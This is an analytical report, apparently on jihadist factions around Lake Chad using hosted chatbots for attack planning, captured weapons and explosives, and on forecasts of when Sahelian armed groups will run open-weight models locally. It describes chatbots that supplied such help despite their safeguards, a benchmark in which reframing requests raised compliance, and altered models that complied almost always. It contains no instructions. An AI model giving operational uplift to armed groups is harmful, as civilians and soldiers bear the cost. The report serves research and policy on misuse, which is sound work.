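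Such programmes take people from both factions, which may weaken the best argument for believing the testimony, that men from two organisations that kill each other's members described similar units, rules and tools. Their agreement would be strong evidence if they had not met since leaving, but men who spent months in the same camp could have picked up a common version from one another without anyone intending to deceive. An interviewer can also supply a common version by accident, because a man who is asked whether he used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini may say yes to all three. Names that interviewees volunteered are much stronger evidence than names they recognised from a list.

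Repeated interviews help expose invented stories, which are hard to keep consistent from one conversation to the next, particularly when the interviewer has studied the group for years and can check names, places and ranks. They are less useful against honest mistakes, which a person may repeat with more confidence the second time.

Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University who also studies jihadists' use of AI, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own work had begun to uncover. His comment is the closest thing to outside confirmation so far. It is stronger evidence than the press retellings because he was not relying on the same 27 people, although France 24 gives no details of what his work is based on.

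Both factions probably trained people to use chatbots and gave the work to particular men. Details such as the size of the units, the date of the first session and the use of each of the six products are less certain, because they may come from only a few people.

### Why the testimony cannot measure uplift

Uplift is how much better someone does a task with a tool than they would have done without it. Former members can compare the group before it had chatbots with the group afterwards, which is a different comparison. Write *S*_before for how well the group did a task in the past, *S*_after for how well it did once it had an AI unit, and *S*_without for how well the same men would have done at that later time if they had never seen a chatbot. The improvement that former members can report is then

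*S*_after − *S*_before = (*S*_after − *S*_without) + (*S*_without − *S*_before).

The first bracket on the right is the uplift from chatbots. The second is the effect of everything else that changed over the same period, including new instructors, captured weapons and experience. Former members' testimony gives only the sum of the two. If the second bracket is larger than the first, most of the improvement would have happened without chatbots.

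Other sources of help may well have played a large part. The Islamic State was sending people to teach ISWAP other skills in the same years, and the group was learning from constant fighting. A group that loses 60 of the 200 men it sent may conclude without any software that it sent too many. ISWAP had at least one other source for each kind of help the former members described.

| Task | What former members reported | Where else the help could have come from |
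|---|---|---|
| Planning | Smaller, better-coordinated attacks | Commanders' own experience, foreign trainers |
| Captured weapons | Identifying and maintaining unfamiliar models | Gun specialists in the unit, printed manuals |
| Explosives | More powerful devices | Experienced bomb-makers, jihadist instructions already in circulation |
| Crossing trenches | Learning to jump on a motorcycle | Films, online videos, practice |
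| Review after attacks | Finding out what had gone wrong | Discussion among the survivors |

Juelich replies that chatbots offer step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions, which the internet did not. This is a good reason to expect some uplift, since a manual cannot explain why a particular captured weapon has jammed, and a search engine returns pages in languages the reader may not know. But nobody has measured any uplift. Juelich did not run or claim a comparison with manuals or web search, and HSToday notes that she does not claim AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

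The make-up of the AI units affects how much they gain from chatbots in two opposing ways. An experienced bomb-maker has less to learn from a chatbot than a novice, which would make the uplift small. But he can also recognise a bad answer, which may kill a novice who follows it. If experts gain more because they can sort good advice from bad, armed groups with skilled members will benefit from AI sooner than beginners working alone.

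Former members are also more likely to remember and report successes than failures. If a chatbot gave a wrong answer, or told a commander what he already knew, they would have little reason to mention it to a researcher two years later. The deaths in motorcycle training are an unusual case of a failure that former members remembered, and they remembered it as part of a success.

ASIS International claims more than Juelich's evidence supports. It treats the interviews as showing an uplift and quotes a passage from the study about combined improvements that made "coordinated multi-site drone attacks" possible. ISWAP's best-known attack of that kind, on four places at once, came in late October 2025, after the latest period that any interviewee could describe, so the interviews can't show that AI played a part in it.

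Other researchers mostly expect AI to improve what armed groups already do. In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), Klein calls it a "force multiplier" that strengthens existing tactics without creating new forms of terrorism. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. CSIS argues that groups keep to such methods because they are dependable, while experiments cost money and expose members to intelligence services.

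The Lake Chad evidence fits the first half of that argument well, since the factions used chatbots to get more out of guns, bombs and motorcycles rather than replace them. It fits the second half less well, because CSIS expects decentralised groups with few scientists to struggle with advanced technology, yet both factions seem to have managed by putting a few technically able men in charge of it. Trying a chatbot also costs almost nothing compared with trying a drone, so the usual reasons for caution are weaker.

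### The companies' replies

The companies' main response to the study, given to the New York Times for its article of 10 July 2026, was that their models' safety measures had improved significantly since 2024, when most of the reported use took place. In ASIS International's account of the response, the companies neither deny that the factions used their products nor give evidence that the same requests would now fail.

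Juelich accepts part of this. She did not test whether the former members' methods would work against current safeguards, and AFP acknowledges that protections may have improved since the fighters defected. But she objects that safeguards were meant to stop requests about explosives and failed to do so for these users. She wants companies to test their systems against organised groups whose members share methods and come back after a refusal, because such groups are much harder to stop than an individual who gives up after one attempt.

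Covert tests by the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), challenge the companies' claim of progress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes how investigators still obtained viable attack plans from common platforms. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, four of the six chatbots that the former members listed. ASIS International also cites a July 2026 Future of Life Institute assessment, which found that AI firms' safety commitments had mostly weakened since 2025. That assessment bears less directly on the companies' reply because it concerns commitments rather than how models respond to requests.

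Because the six chatbots came from American and Chinese companies, no single government can regulate all of them. Chow reports growing calls for the two countries to discuss misuse by armed groups in their talks on AI safety.

### Hosted chatbots or models on the group's own computers

No published report on the study mentions an interviewee who described running a model on the group's own computer. HSToday and ASIS International mention user accounts and paid subscriptions, and HSToday adds that users could lose an account. These are features of hosted services, since a downloaded model runs without an account or a subscription.

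A former member who reports using DeepSeek could mean either the company's hosted chatbot or its open-weight models. Chow's article refers to the chatbot. Grok is ambiguous in the same way, because its developer, xAI, released the weights of an early version in 2024. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, though DeepSeek has published smaller ones that would fit. The most useful question to ask former members would be whether the program still worked without an internet connection.

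The dates also weaken the evidence about DeepSeek. Few people outside China had heard of its chatbot before January 2025, and most of the interviewees had left the factions by then. Some may have learned of it earlier from their trainers. If not, the evidence may come mainly from the one man who could speak about 2025.

It is also unclear from the laptops whether the group ran downloaded models or used chatbots online. The trainers supplied the laptops with software for encryption and private browsing. Encryption would protect a downloaded model if a laptop were captured, but it would protect any other file too, and private browsing is useful only online.

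The factions had little reason to run their own models in those years. The hosted models were more capable, other people set them up and helped to pay for them, and trainers taught members how to use them. Former members said they could cope with the refusals they got, which, if frequent, would have been the obvious reason to switch to a model they could alter. A faction that later lost its accounts, or the contacts abroad who maintained them, would have a stronger reason to run its own model.

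The chatbots ran on the companies' servers, so the companies' logs, if they still exist, may be better evidence than the interviewees' memories. Finding an account linked to one of the units among hundreds of millions would be hard, because the trainers' software disguised the users' location and outsiders helped manage the subscriptions. Anthropic's recent list of misuse cases names no jihadist group, but it covers only a period after the testimony ends. A laptop seized from an AI unit, or a phone number that a former member remembers using to register, would give a company something specific to search for.

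## Forecasts of how soon armed groups would use open-weight AI, 2018 to 2026

No one has documented a Sahelian or Lake Chad group running an open-weight model on its own computers, and the chatbots that former Boko Haram members described were apparently hosted. Researchers have been warning about terrorist use of AI since at least 2018, but their forecasts differ in what they expect and in how easily evidence could disprove them. Of the five forecasts below, only the oldest gives even an approximate date.

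### The forecasts and what would contradict them

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 researchers, covered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. In one of its scenarios, terrorists repurpose commercial AI products, for instance by using drones or self-driving vehicles to deliver explosives. This could be tested as a forecast that some terrorist group would attack with a commercial product that depends on AI by early 2023. The five years applied to the technology rather than to its use by terrorists, so the absence of such an attack by then would weaken the forecast without refuting it.

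The test also depends on what counts as AI. If the flight-control software that steadies an ordinary camera drone counts, the Islamic State had already carried out the scenario over Mosul before the report appeared. The forecast is much bolder if the product must recognise a target or find its own way. Brundage and colleagues also questioned whether researchers should always publish their work openly, but at the time no one could download a language model capable of giving useful military advice.

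Broekaert and Clarke forecast a less dramatic effect in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, an essay for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. They argue that AI makes the worst cases worse but adds only moderately to the harm from likelier uses, such as propaganda and planning, although small gains can compound. They say violent groups usually adopt a technology in four phases: clumsy experiments, refinement, a sharp rise in effective use, and a contest with the security services. They put no dates on these phases. If they are right, a group's ordinary operations should improve gradually after it starts using AI. A group that became far deadlier within months, demonstrably because of AI, would contradict them. Slow change is harder to count as evidence against them, because they don't quantify "moderately" and compounding could still produce a large effect later.

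Their own evidence concerns Islamic State media. Supporters had published basic advice on using ChatGPT safely by August 2023, and the AI-generated newsreaders of 2024 led them to argue about whether believers may use such tools at all. Later videos blurred the newsreader's face. In June 2025 the magazine of the Islamic State's Afghan branch called the use of AI a religious duty for every Muslim, then retracted the phrase. Broekaert and Clarke found its practical advice shallow. Two years of advice had produced little expertise, which is consistent with slow early adoption. But supporters' magazines are weak evidence of what commanders do in private, and the former Boko Haram members said that foreign instructors were teaching chatbot use in person during those years.

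Broekaert and Clarke also draw on older research that separates written instructions from skill learned through practice. The Islamic State's car bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul, mainly because so many of its engineers had died. A chatbot could have given their replacements instructions but not the engineers' experience. People who expect modest effects and people who expect large ones probably disagree mainly about how much of that experience a model can replace.

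In July 2026, CSIS expected AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It expected terrorist groups to rely on commercial and open-source tools that are already in wide use, and less skilled attackers to become modestly more competent. The first prediction is nearly impossible to disprove, since no insurgent group could train a leading model itself. The second would be wrong if unskilled attackers bungled as many attacks as before, or if groups suddenly carried out many more sophisticated ones, but CSIS gives no date or size for either outcome. The effect of AI would also be hard to isolate. In one of CSIS's examples, Indian investigators say that a man accused over the November 2025 bombing in Delhi, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, learned from both ChatGPT and YouTube.

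Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, is more concerned that a model's release cannot be undone. In the organisation's press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (1 July 2026), he warned that developers are "inadvertently creating models they cannot control". The organisation argues that nobody can recall an open-weight model once copies are circulating, and that terrorists could run altered copies offline, where no provider could see them. The first claim would be refuted if a developer withdrew a popular open model and every copy disappeared, but this is very unlikely. The second claim is about what groups could do. It would become a forecast if Hadley added a year by which some armed group will run such a copy, but the press release gives none.

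The most systematic of the five is Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They ask whether insurgencies, civil wars and other conflicts below the level of great-power war raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as AI improves. They treat that harm as a product:

expected harm = rate of attempts × rate of success × severity.

They then judge how likely each factor is to rise, using a British intelligence scale in which "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely" 55 to 75 and "highly likely" 80 to 90. Each cell below gives their judgement for the near term, then for a later period "as AI capabilities advance".

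| Route to more harm | Attempts | Success | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills that people carry out of war zones | Unlikely, then unlikely | Likely, then highly likely | Unlikely, then realistic possibility |
| Attack planning with AI | Realistic possibility, then likely | Realistic possibility, then likely | Unlikely, then realistic possibility |
| Coordination between groups through AI | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Unlikely, then realistic possibility |

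They think the only likely near-term increase would come from people, such as drone pilots who take skills from one war to another. They do not expect more severe attacks soon, because an attacker must still obtain materials, build a working device and put it in place undetected. They point out that bomb-making manuals were freely available for decades without producing a surge of sophisticated attacks. A mass-casualty attack carried out mainly on a chatbot's advice, by a group with no previous ability of that kind, would be strong evidence against their view.

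Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings give the direction of a change but not its size, and that all the ratings assume armed groups get hold of sufficiently capable AI. The paper does not forecast when that will happen. It also gives no end date for "near term", so no one could say that the period had ended. Because the paper is about catastrophic terrorism, it is less informative about attacks such as a raid on an army base in Borno.

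### Three lags that forecasts merge

An open-weight model that can do a dangerous task is only one of the things an armed group needs. Somebody must also be able to run the model on a computer the group can get, and the group must decide to use it. Write *t* for the date when a hosted model can first do the task, *G* for the time until an open-weight model can do it too, *H* for the further time until such a model runs on an affordable computer, and *A* for the time from then until the group first uses it. The date of first use is then

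*t* + *G* + *H* + *A*.

Laboratories can measure *G*, and anyone with the right hardware can estimate *H*. *A* depends on the group and is the hardest of the three to observe.

Many writers move from how far open models lag behind closed ones (*G*) to how soon armed groups will use them, without noticing that these are different questions. CSIS writes that the newest open models are probably not far behind those of the large firms, and infers that terrorists can exploit AI more easily. Semafor's short item *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions Boko Haram's chatbots, although it notes that the group used "mostly closed" models. A shorter *G* brings forward the earliest date on which a group could use an open model for a new task, but it doesn't show whether the group will want to.

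A group could also avoid *H* by renting time on a provider's server, where open models are cheap. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cost of one very long test run at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. But the group would then depend on a provider again and lose the main advantage of an open model.

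### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

The best-known measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, which puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others that normally need ten years' experience. It also had the models try to break into simulated company networks. One of these takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

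On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February. On the 32-step network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. This puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may just be bad at following a long plan. AISI also warns against applying the figure to anything other than hacking.

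A lag of this kind is the age of the hosted model that an open one has just matched, so it does not show how long open models will take to match today's best hosted model. In April 2026 two hosted models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned that its July estimate could not predict whether open models would make the same jump. An open model had done so by December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which published the weights in November, with a hosted model from June. The two performed about equally on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. If the gap is constant, open models are improving as fast as the hosted ones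 they follow.

Other groups have measured the lag with different tests. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. It also gives a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Another Epoch AI calculation found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, measured the lag in hacking alone. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, found that GLM-5.2 matched a hosted model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to reach earlier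 top scores.

| Source and date | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the leaders | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders | 4 |
| CAISI, 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
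| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 to 5 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Benchmark scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 (93 days) |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Benchmark scores | Amazon Ergo | 6 (177 days) |

The CAISI rows give the time from the earlier hosted model to GLM-5.2's release in June, and the December AISI row gives the time from June to either Kimi K3.1 Pro's release in October or the release of its weights in November. Every estimate falls between three and seven months. The estimates probably differ because of the choice of test and comparison model, since those for Kimi K3.1 Pro alone range from three to five months. The increase in Epoch AI's general measure, from three months to four, is too small to call a trend.

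Hacking is an odd measure to use for the Sahel, where armed groups reportedly used chatbots for planning, repairs and explosives. Governments measure it because it is dangerous, easy to score automatically and close to what the models are good at. Nobody has published a comparable lag for advice on running an ambush, so the general figures are the nearest substitute.

### When such models run on affordable computers

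Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best hosted ones of six to twelve months earlier. This lag covers *G* and *H* together, so adding the four to seven months to it would count part of the wait twice. Epoch AI thinks the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to have been trained for particular benchmarks.

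In its data, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 30 on a general index of ability. Commanders around Lake Chad were reportedly consulting chatbots at about that time. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that could run on one gaming graphics card and scored 41 on the same index. It answered 62 per cent of a set of very hard science questions correctly, against 49 per cent for GPT-4o. So about eight months after GPT-4o came out, a person with a good gaming computer could run a model that did better on these tests, without an account. The comparison leaves out abilities that might matter to a commander, such as searching the web, recognising a weapon in a photograph or answering well in Hausa or Kanuri.

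*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026, instead tracks the best open model that would run on an expensive laptop, a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, the most anyone could buy in either 2024 or 2026. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The arithmetic is correct, but a score of 47 doesn't make a model 4.7 times as useful as one that scores 10. The more solid finding is that almost all of the improvement came from better models, since the hardware hardly changed. A computer that a group bought in 2024 would therefore have become more useful without any further smuggling.

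The price of a graphics card is unlikely to stop these groups. It is somewhat more than smugglers charge for the first year of a Starlink connection, which several groups already pay for. Electricity is a bigger problem, because the card draws several hundred watts and needs a desktop computer, while a hosted chatbot needs only a phone and a signal. A group also needs someone who can install the model and keep it working. An organisation that runs a media department or adapts drones in a workshop could do all of this, but a hosted chatbot is easier to use.

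So for the requests that former members described, *G* and *H* were largely over by early 2025, and the remaining wait was *A*. The lag between open and hosted models matters much more for abilities that hosted models have only recently gained.

### When a group takes up an open model

None of the five forecasts estimates *A*, which no laboratory can measure. Broekaert and Clarke come closest, citing the scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's list of what makes a technology attractive to violent groups: it should be cheap, portable, easy to hide, simple to use, available in shops, and work well with other new technologies. An open-weight model does well on most of these. It costs nothing to download and fits on a small drive. It does worst on simplicity, since a hosted chatbot is easier to use.

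The Islamic State's published advice supports the same conclusion. The Afghan branch's bulletins of 2025 dealt mainly with hosted chatbots and recommended one that promised privacy. People who worry about surveillance have reason to prefer a model that runs offline, yet even the magazine whose writers worried about it most sent readers to a company's server. The writers may not have known that they could run a model offline, and a single well-informed instructor could teach them.

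Stricter safeguards or lost accounts could shorten *A*, and so could an instructor who brings a computer with the model already installed, which would spare the group the hardest part. Kempkey and colleagues emphasise this kind of transfer between people, noting that downloads supply only the technology, while people learn in war zones how to use it under fire. In their view, only human skill has spread this way so far, not AI.

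Anyone forecasting *A* would also have to specify the stage of adoption, such as first use or routine use. In the paper's data, drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. A 2020 forecast that cartels would use armed drones would have come true that year, while routine use took another year or two. The difference between the two stages is even larger for an open model, because first use could be one man trying it on a laptop.

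### The Tech Against Terrorism test

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published what it called the first benchmark designed for terrorist misuse. It tested whether 27 leading models, both hosted and open-weight, would help an attacker, rather than whether they could. The test used almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses of technology, each a single question with no follow-up. The organisation funded the work itself.

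About a third of the answers gave what the paper calls usable uplift, meaning more help than an easy web search would have found. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of cases they began with a refusal but then supplied the content, so counting those answers as refusals would have made the models look safer than they were. That means roughly three in four of the answers that were not outright refusals gave usable uplift.

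The models refused about 80 per cent of requests concerning explosives but only about a third of those in some other weapons categories. Reframing a request without changing its technical content raised the rate of compliance from 17 to 42 per cent. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, and Tech Against Terrorism concluded that whether a model was open or closed did not determine whether it was good or bad.

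Two of the 27 were open-weight models that someone had altered to remove their safeguards, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Including them raises the headline figure. If each model answered the same number of prompts, these two supplied about 7 per cent of the answers. If everything they agreed to do was also useful, the share of useful answers from the other 25 falls to about 28 per cent. That is still a lot of help, but it is the better figure for judging models as their developers release them.

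The test used only English, so it can't show how the models respond in the languages spoken around Lake Chad. It covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that the organisation has listed. Because it allowed one question and no second attempt, it probably understates what a persistent user could obtain, and Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor. The results could be too high in another respect, because no real person tried to act on the answers. An answer may contain more than a web search and still be wrong, or be useless to someone who lacks the materials. The figures therefore describe how readily models help, and they don't measure how much better an armed group would perform.

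Other tests support the finding that some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help an AI agent develop hacking tools and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. AISI reported that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open models.

### Proposals to act where open models are distributed

Tech Against Terrorism proposes acting at "the distribution and evaluation layers", meaning the websites that share open models and the tests before release. It says it does not want a ban on the models. It wants developers to test separately for terrorist misuse, and governments to track the circulation of altered models as a security problem. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues had already suggested assessing the risks of some research before publication and giving access to it through a central licence.

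Two Chinese developers tried a similar delay in 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, only to selected security partners. By mid-October Barry was ranking it as the top open-weight model, which suggests that the weights were public within about two months. The delay may have given the partners time to repair their software, but it protected nobody permanently.

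Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the model's weights. Even so, AISI found the model equal to a leading hosted model of June 2026 on its simulated networks. The model might have scored higher without the removal, though only Moonshot could say by how much. With the data removed, it was still no further behind the hosted models than the usual few months.

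Governments have mostly not focused on open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain hosted models and, so far, apparently no open ones. Supporters of open release argue that defenders need these models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can be reused against millions. A critic in the same article answers that attackers change tactics in a week and hospitals cannot. Both arguments concern hacking, where attackers and defenders work on the same software, so they are of little help in judging a model that advises on explosives, which offers a village militia no comparable defence.

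The websites that share models would be the most practical place to intervene, but CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on Hugging Face alone on 26 May 2026, so any screening would have to be largely automatic. Removing altered versions from the main sites would make them harder for someone working alone to find. It would do less against a group with helpers abroad, because one person can download a model and pass on copies, as supporters do with jihadist videos after Telegram deletes a channel. Filtering hacking or biology out of the training data would not affect most of what the AI units around Lake Chad reportedly asked about.

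## How the forecasts compare with the record

The time armed groups took to adopt earlier technologies is the closest substitute for measuring how long they will take to start using an open-weight model once it runs on a computer they can buy. A laboratory test can't measure that delay.

### Dates of first use

Each date range below starts with the earliest unconfirmed claim of use or, if there is none, the date when the group could first have had the product. It ends with the date when a source documents the use. For armed drones, the first date always comes from a claim, because attacks are hard to hide.

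| Technology | JNIM | FLA and its predecessor | ISWAP | ISSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted messaging | 2017 to October 2020 | No dated evidence | 2016 to 2023 | April 2016 to October 2020 |
| Scouting drones | 2017 to 2018 | No case before its armed attacks | 2014 (as Boko Haram) to early 2022 | 2015 to August 2022 |
| Armed drones | September 2023 | July to September 2024 | November to December 2024 | May 2025 to January 2026, if at all |
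| Starlink | 2023 to June 2024 | 2023 to July 2024 | 2023 to December 2024 | 2023 to June 2024 |
| AI-generated media | August 2022 to June 2026 | August 2022 to September 2026, unofficial accounts only | By June 2025, editing only | No documented case |
| Hosted chatbots | No documented case | No documented case | 2023 to December 2024 | No documented case |
| Open-weight models on the group's own computers | No documented case | No documented case | No documented case | No documented case |

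JAS has no column because few sources separate it from ISWAP, though its former members describe chatbot use in the same years. The chatbot range ends in December 2024 because the interviewees were last involved with the groups that year, according to ADF Magazine. One man could speak about 2025, but by then the AI units already existed.

The entries for AI-generated media are hard to compare with each other. Africanews' *Mali's information war is increasingly being shaped by AI* (2026) reports that AI is more evident in spaces linked to the FLA than in JNIM's output. But the FLA-linked accounts are unofficial, while JNIM's own media wing published its posters. The Timbuktu Institute's *In Mali, generative AI joins the information war* calls JNIM's use a "still-timid" experiment, so JNIM has the firmest date but has done the least with the technology.

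### How long each adoption took

| Technology | Counted from | Counted to | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted messaging | WhatsApp's encryption, April 2016 | JNIM and ISSP | Up to 54 |
| Armed drones | Islamic State attacks in Iraq, October 2016 to July 2017 | JNIM | 74 to 83 |
| Armed drones | JNIM, September 2023 | FLA's predecessor | 10 |
| Armed drones | JNIM, September 2023 | ISWAP | 15 |
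| Armed drones | JNIM, September 2023 | ISSP | 28 |
| Starlink | Service in Nigeria, 2023 | JNIM or ISSP | Up to 18 |
| AI-generated posters | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | JNIM | Up to 46 |
| Hosted chatbots | ChatGPT, November 2022 | ISWAP's first training session, if in 2023 | 1 to 13 |

Armed drones took more than six years to spread from Iraq to JNIM, then reached three more groups in the region within 28 months. Milnes and Lyammouri describe the same delay across Africa, where armed groups made only limited use of drones until mid-2024 despite the earlier examples in the Middle East. The dates for the three later groups depend on which attack counts as each group's first, which is disputed. If the FLA's predecessor is counted from September 2024, ISWAP from November 2024 and ISSP from May 2025, they followed JNIM by 12, 14 and 20 months.

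The lags of 10 and 15 months each measure only the time between two dates, and the evidence doesn't support reading them as a technique spreading outwards from JNIM and speeding up as it went. Neither the separatists nor ISWAP is known to have learned anything from JNIM. The separatists' Ukrainian course took place about ten months before Tinzaouaten, around the time of JNIM's first attack, so they were already training when the lag begins. ISWAP's instructors came from the Middle East.

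ISWAP belonged to the network that had used armed drones in Iraq. Its lag, counted from those attacks, is between 7 years 5 months and 8 years 2 months, longer than JNIM's. The raid on Wajiroko therefore counts as either quick or very slow adoption, depending on where the count starts.

Lyammouri and Milnes report that one group adopted a drone capability two months after another. This is the fastest case, so it can't be treated as the typical lag. Groups that train at the same time in different places would also adopt a capability within a short interval, even without any contact.

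The figure for chatbots is the shortest in the table and has the weakest evidence. It depends on former members' memories and could be as long as 25 months. Counting from ChatGPT's release also makes the group look faster, because other chatbots existed earlier, though few people outside the industry had used one.

### One forecast worked through

A forecast for open-weight models adds together the time until an open model can do a task, the time until that model runs on an affordable computer and the time until a group adopts it. AISI put the first at four to seven months for hacking. If we set hardware aside for now, a forecaster needs only a figure for the third, and the obvious source is the table of lags.

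The chatbot pattern gives a total of 5 months (4 + 1) to 20 months (7 + 13). The pattern of armed drones moving from Iraq to JNIM gives 78 months (4 + 74) to 90 months (7 + 83), or about seven years. Both totals use the same measurement of the gap between open and hosted models, 4 to 7 months, and take the third part from groups in the same wars.

The table below repeats the calculation with other figures. The second-to-last column doubles AISI's range, because *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The last column instead uses the six to twelve months that Epoch AI found for consumer hardware, which already include the gap.

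| Pattern for the group's own delay | Delay | With a gap of 4 to 7 months | With a gap of 8 to 14 months | With consumer hardware, 6 to 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, first training in 2023 | 1 to 13 | 5 to 20 | 9 to 27 | 7 to 25 |
| Chatbots, first training by the end of 2024 | 1 to 25 | 5 to 32 | 9 to 39 | 7 to 37 |
| Armed drones, from JNIM to the other groups | 10 to 28 | 14 to 35 | 18 to 42 | 16 to 40 |
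| Armed drones, from Iraq to JNIM | 74 to 83 | 78 to 90 | 82 to 97 | 80 to 95 |

All figures are in months. Either end of the range changes by at most seven months within a row, but by about six years between the top and bottom rows. Doubling the gap probably overstates it, since AISI ran its own tests rather than public ones and thinks its set-up slightly underestimated what the open models could do. Epoch AI's four-month average for general ability is at the bottom of AISI's range. Whether open models trail by four months or eight therefore makes very little difference to a forecast of when a Sahelian group will use one, though it matters a great deal to people who defend computer networks.

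The forecast based on the chatbot pattern can already be checked. By January 2025, an open model that ran on a gaming graphics card did better than GPT-4o on general tests. Adding ISWAP's lag of 1 to 13 months puts the first local use of a model as good as GPT-4o between February 2025 and February 2026. That period has passed without a documented case. The drone pattern puts the first use between March and December 2031, so that forecast can't be tested for years.

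One explanation is that the way armed groups adopted chatbots is a poor guide to how they would adopt open models. When Islamic State instructors brought chatbots to ISWAP, the group had nothing that did the same job, and the instructors also set up the accounts. An open model would have to replace a service that already works, and somebody would have to install it. The other explanation is that a group has adopted an open model and no outsider knows.

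### Why chatbots spread faster than armed drones

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, has the best-known theory of why some military innovations spread quickly and others barely spread. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that it depends on how much money an innovation takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Horowitz called an organisation's ability to meet both demands its adoption capacity. In a separate study, he applied the theory to armed groups' use of suicide bombing. The method cost little, but groups had to recruit and train differently to use it, and older groups with settled habits adopted it less often. Groups with ties to one that already used it were more likely to adopt it.

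Cost explains little of the difference between these cases. The drones the FLA used in the Gao attack, and the training beforehand, cost little compared with a single large ransom. A year of chatbot subscriptions costs even less, but a group that can afford either will not choose between them on price.

The organisational demands differ much more. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that Gao required a team of about 54 and thousands of hours of training. They adjusted Ukrainian training figures for ten conditions, including how many recruits grew up with game controllers, because pilots who have used two small joysticks for years learn faster. An AI unit around Lake Chad had at most 20 members, including experienced bomb-makers and engineers, who had to learn how to ask the AI questions and judge its answers.

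Training also uses up drones before an attack begins, and the FLA would have to buy more to train its next set of pilots. Using a chatbot consumes nothing that smugglers must replace. This may explain why both Boko Haram factions reached near-routine use of chatbots in about two years, while JNIM's drone attacks, which began earlier, have shown no new capability since mid-2025.

Adam Dolnik's *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007) compared groups that invented new methods with groups that did not. He found that most are conservative about their methods, and that when they change, they usually improve a method they already use. In his account, the causes of change include a group's resources, its openness to new ideas, contact with other groups, and countermeasures that stop the old method from working.

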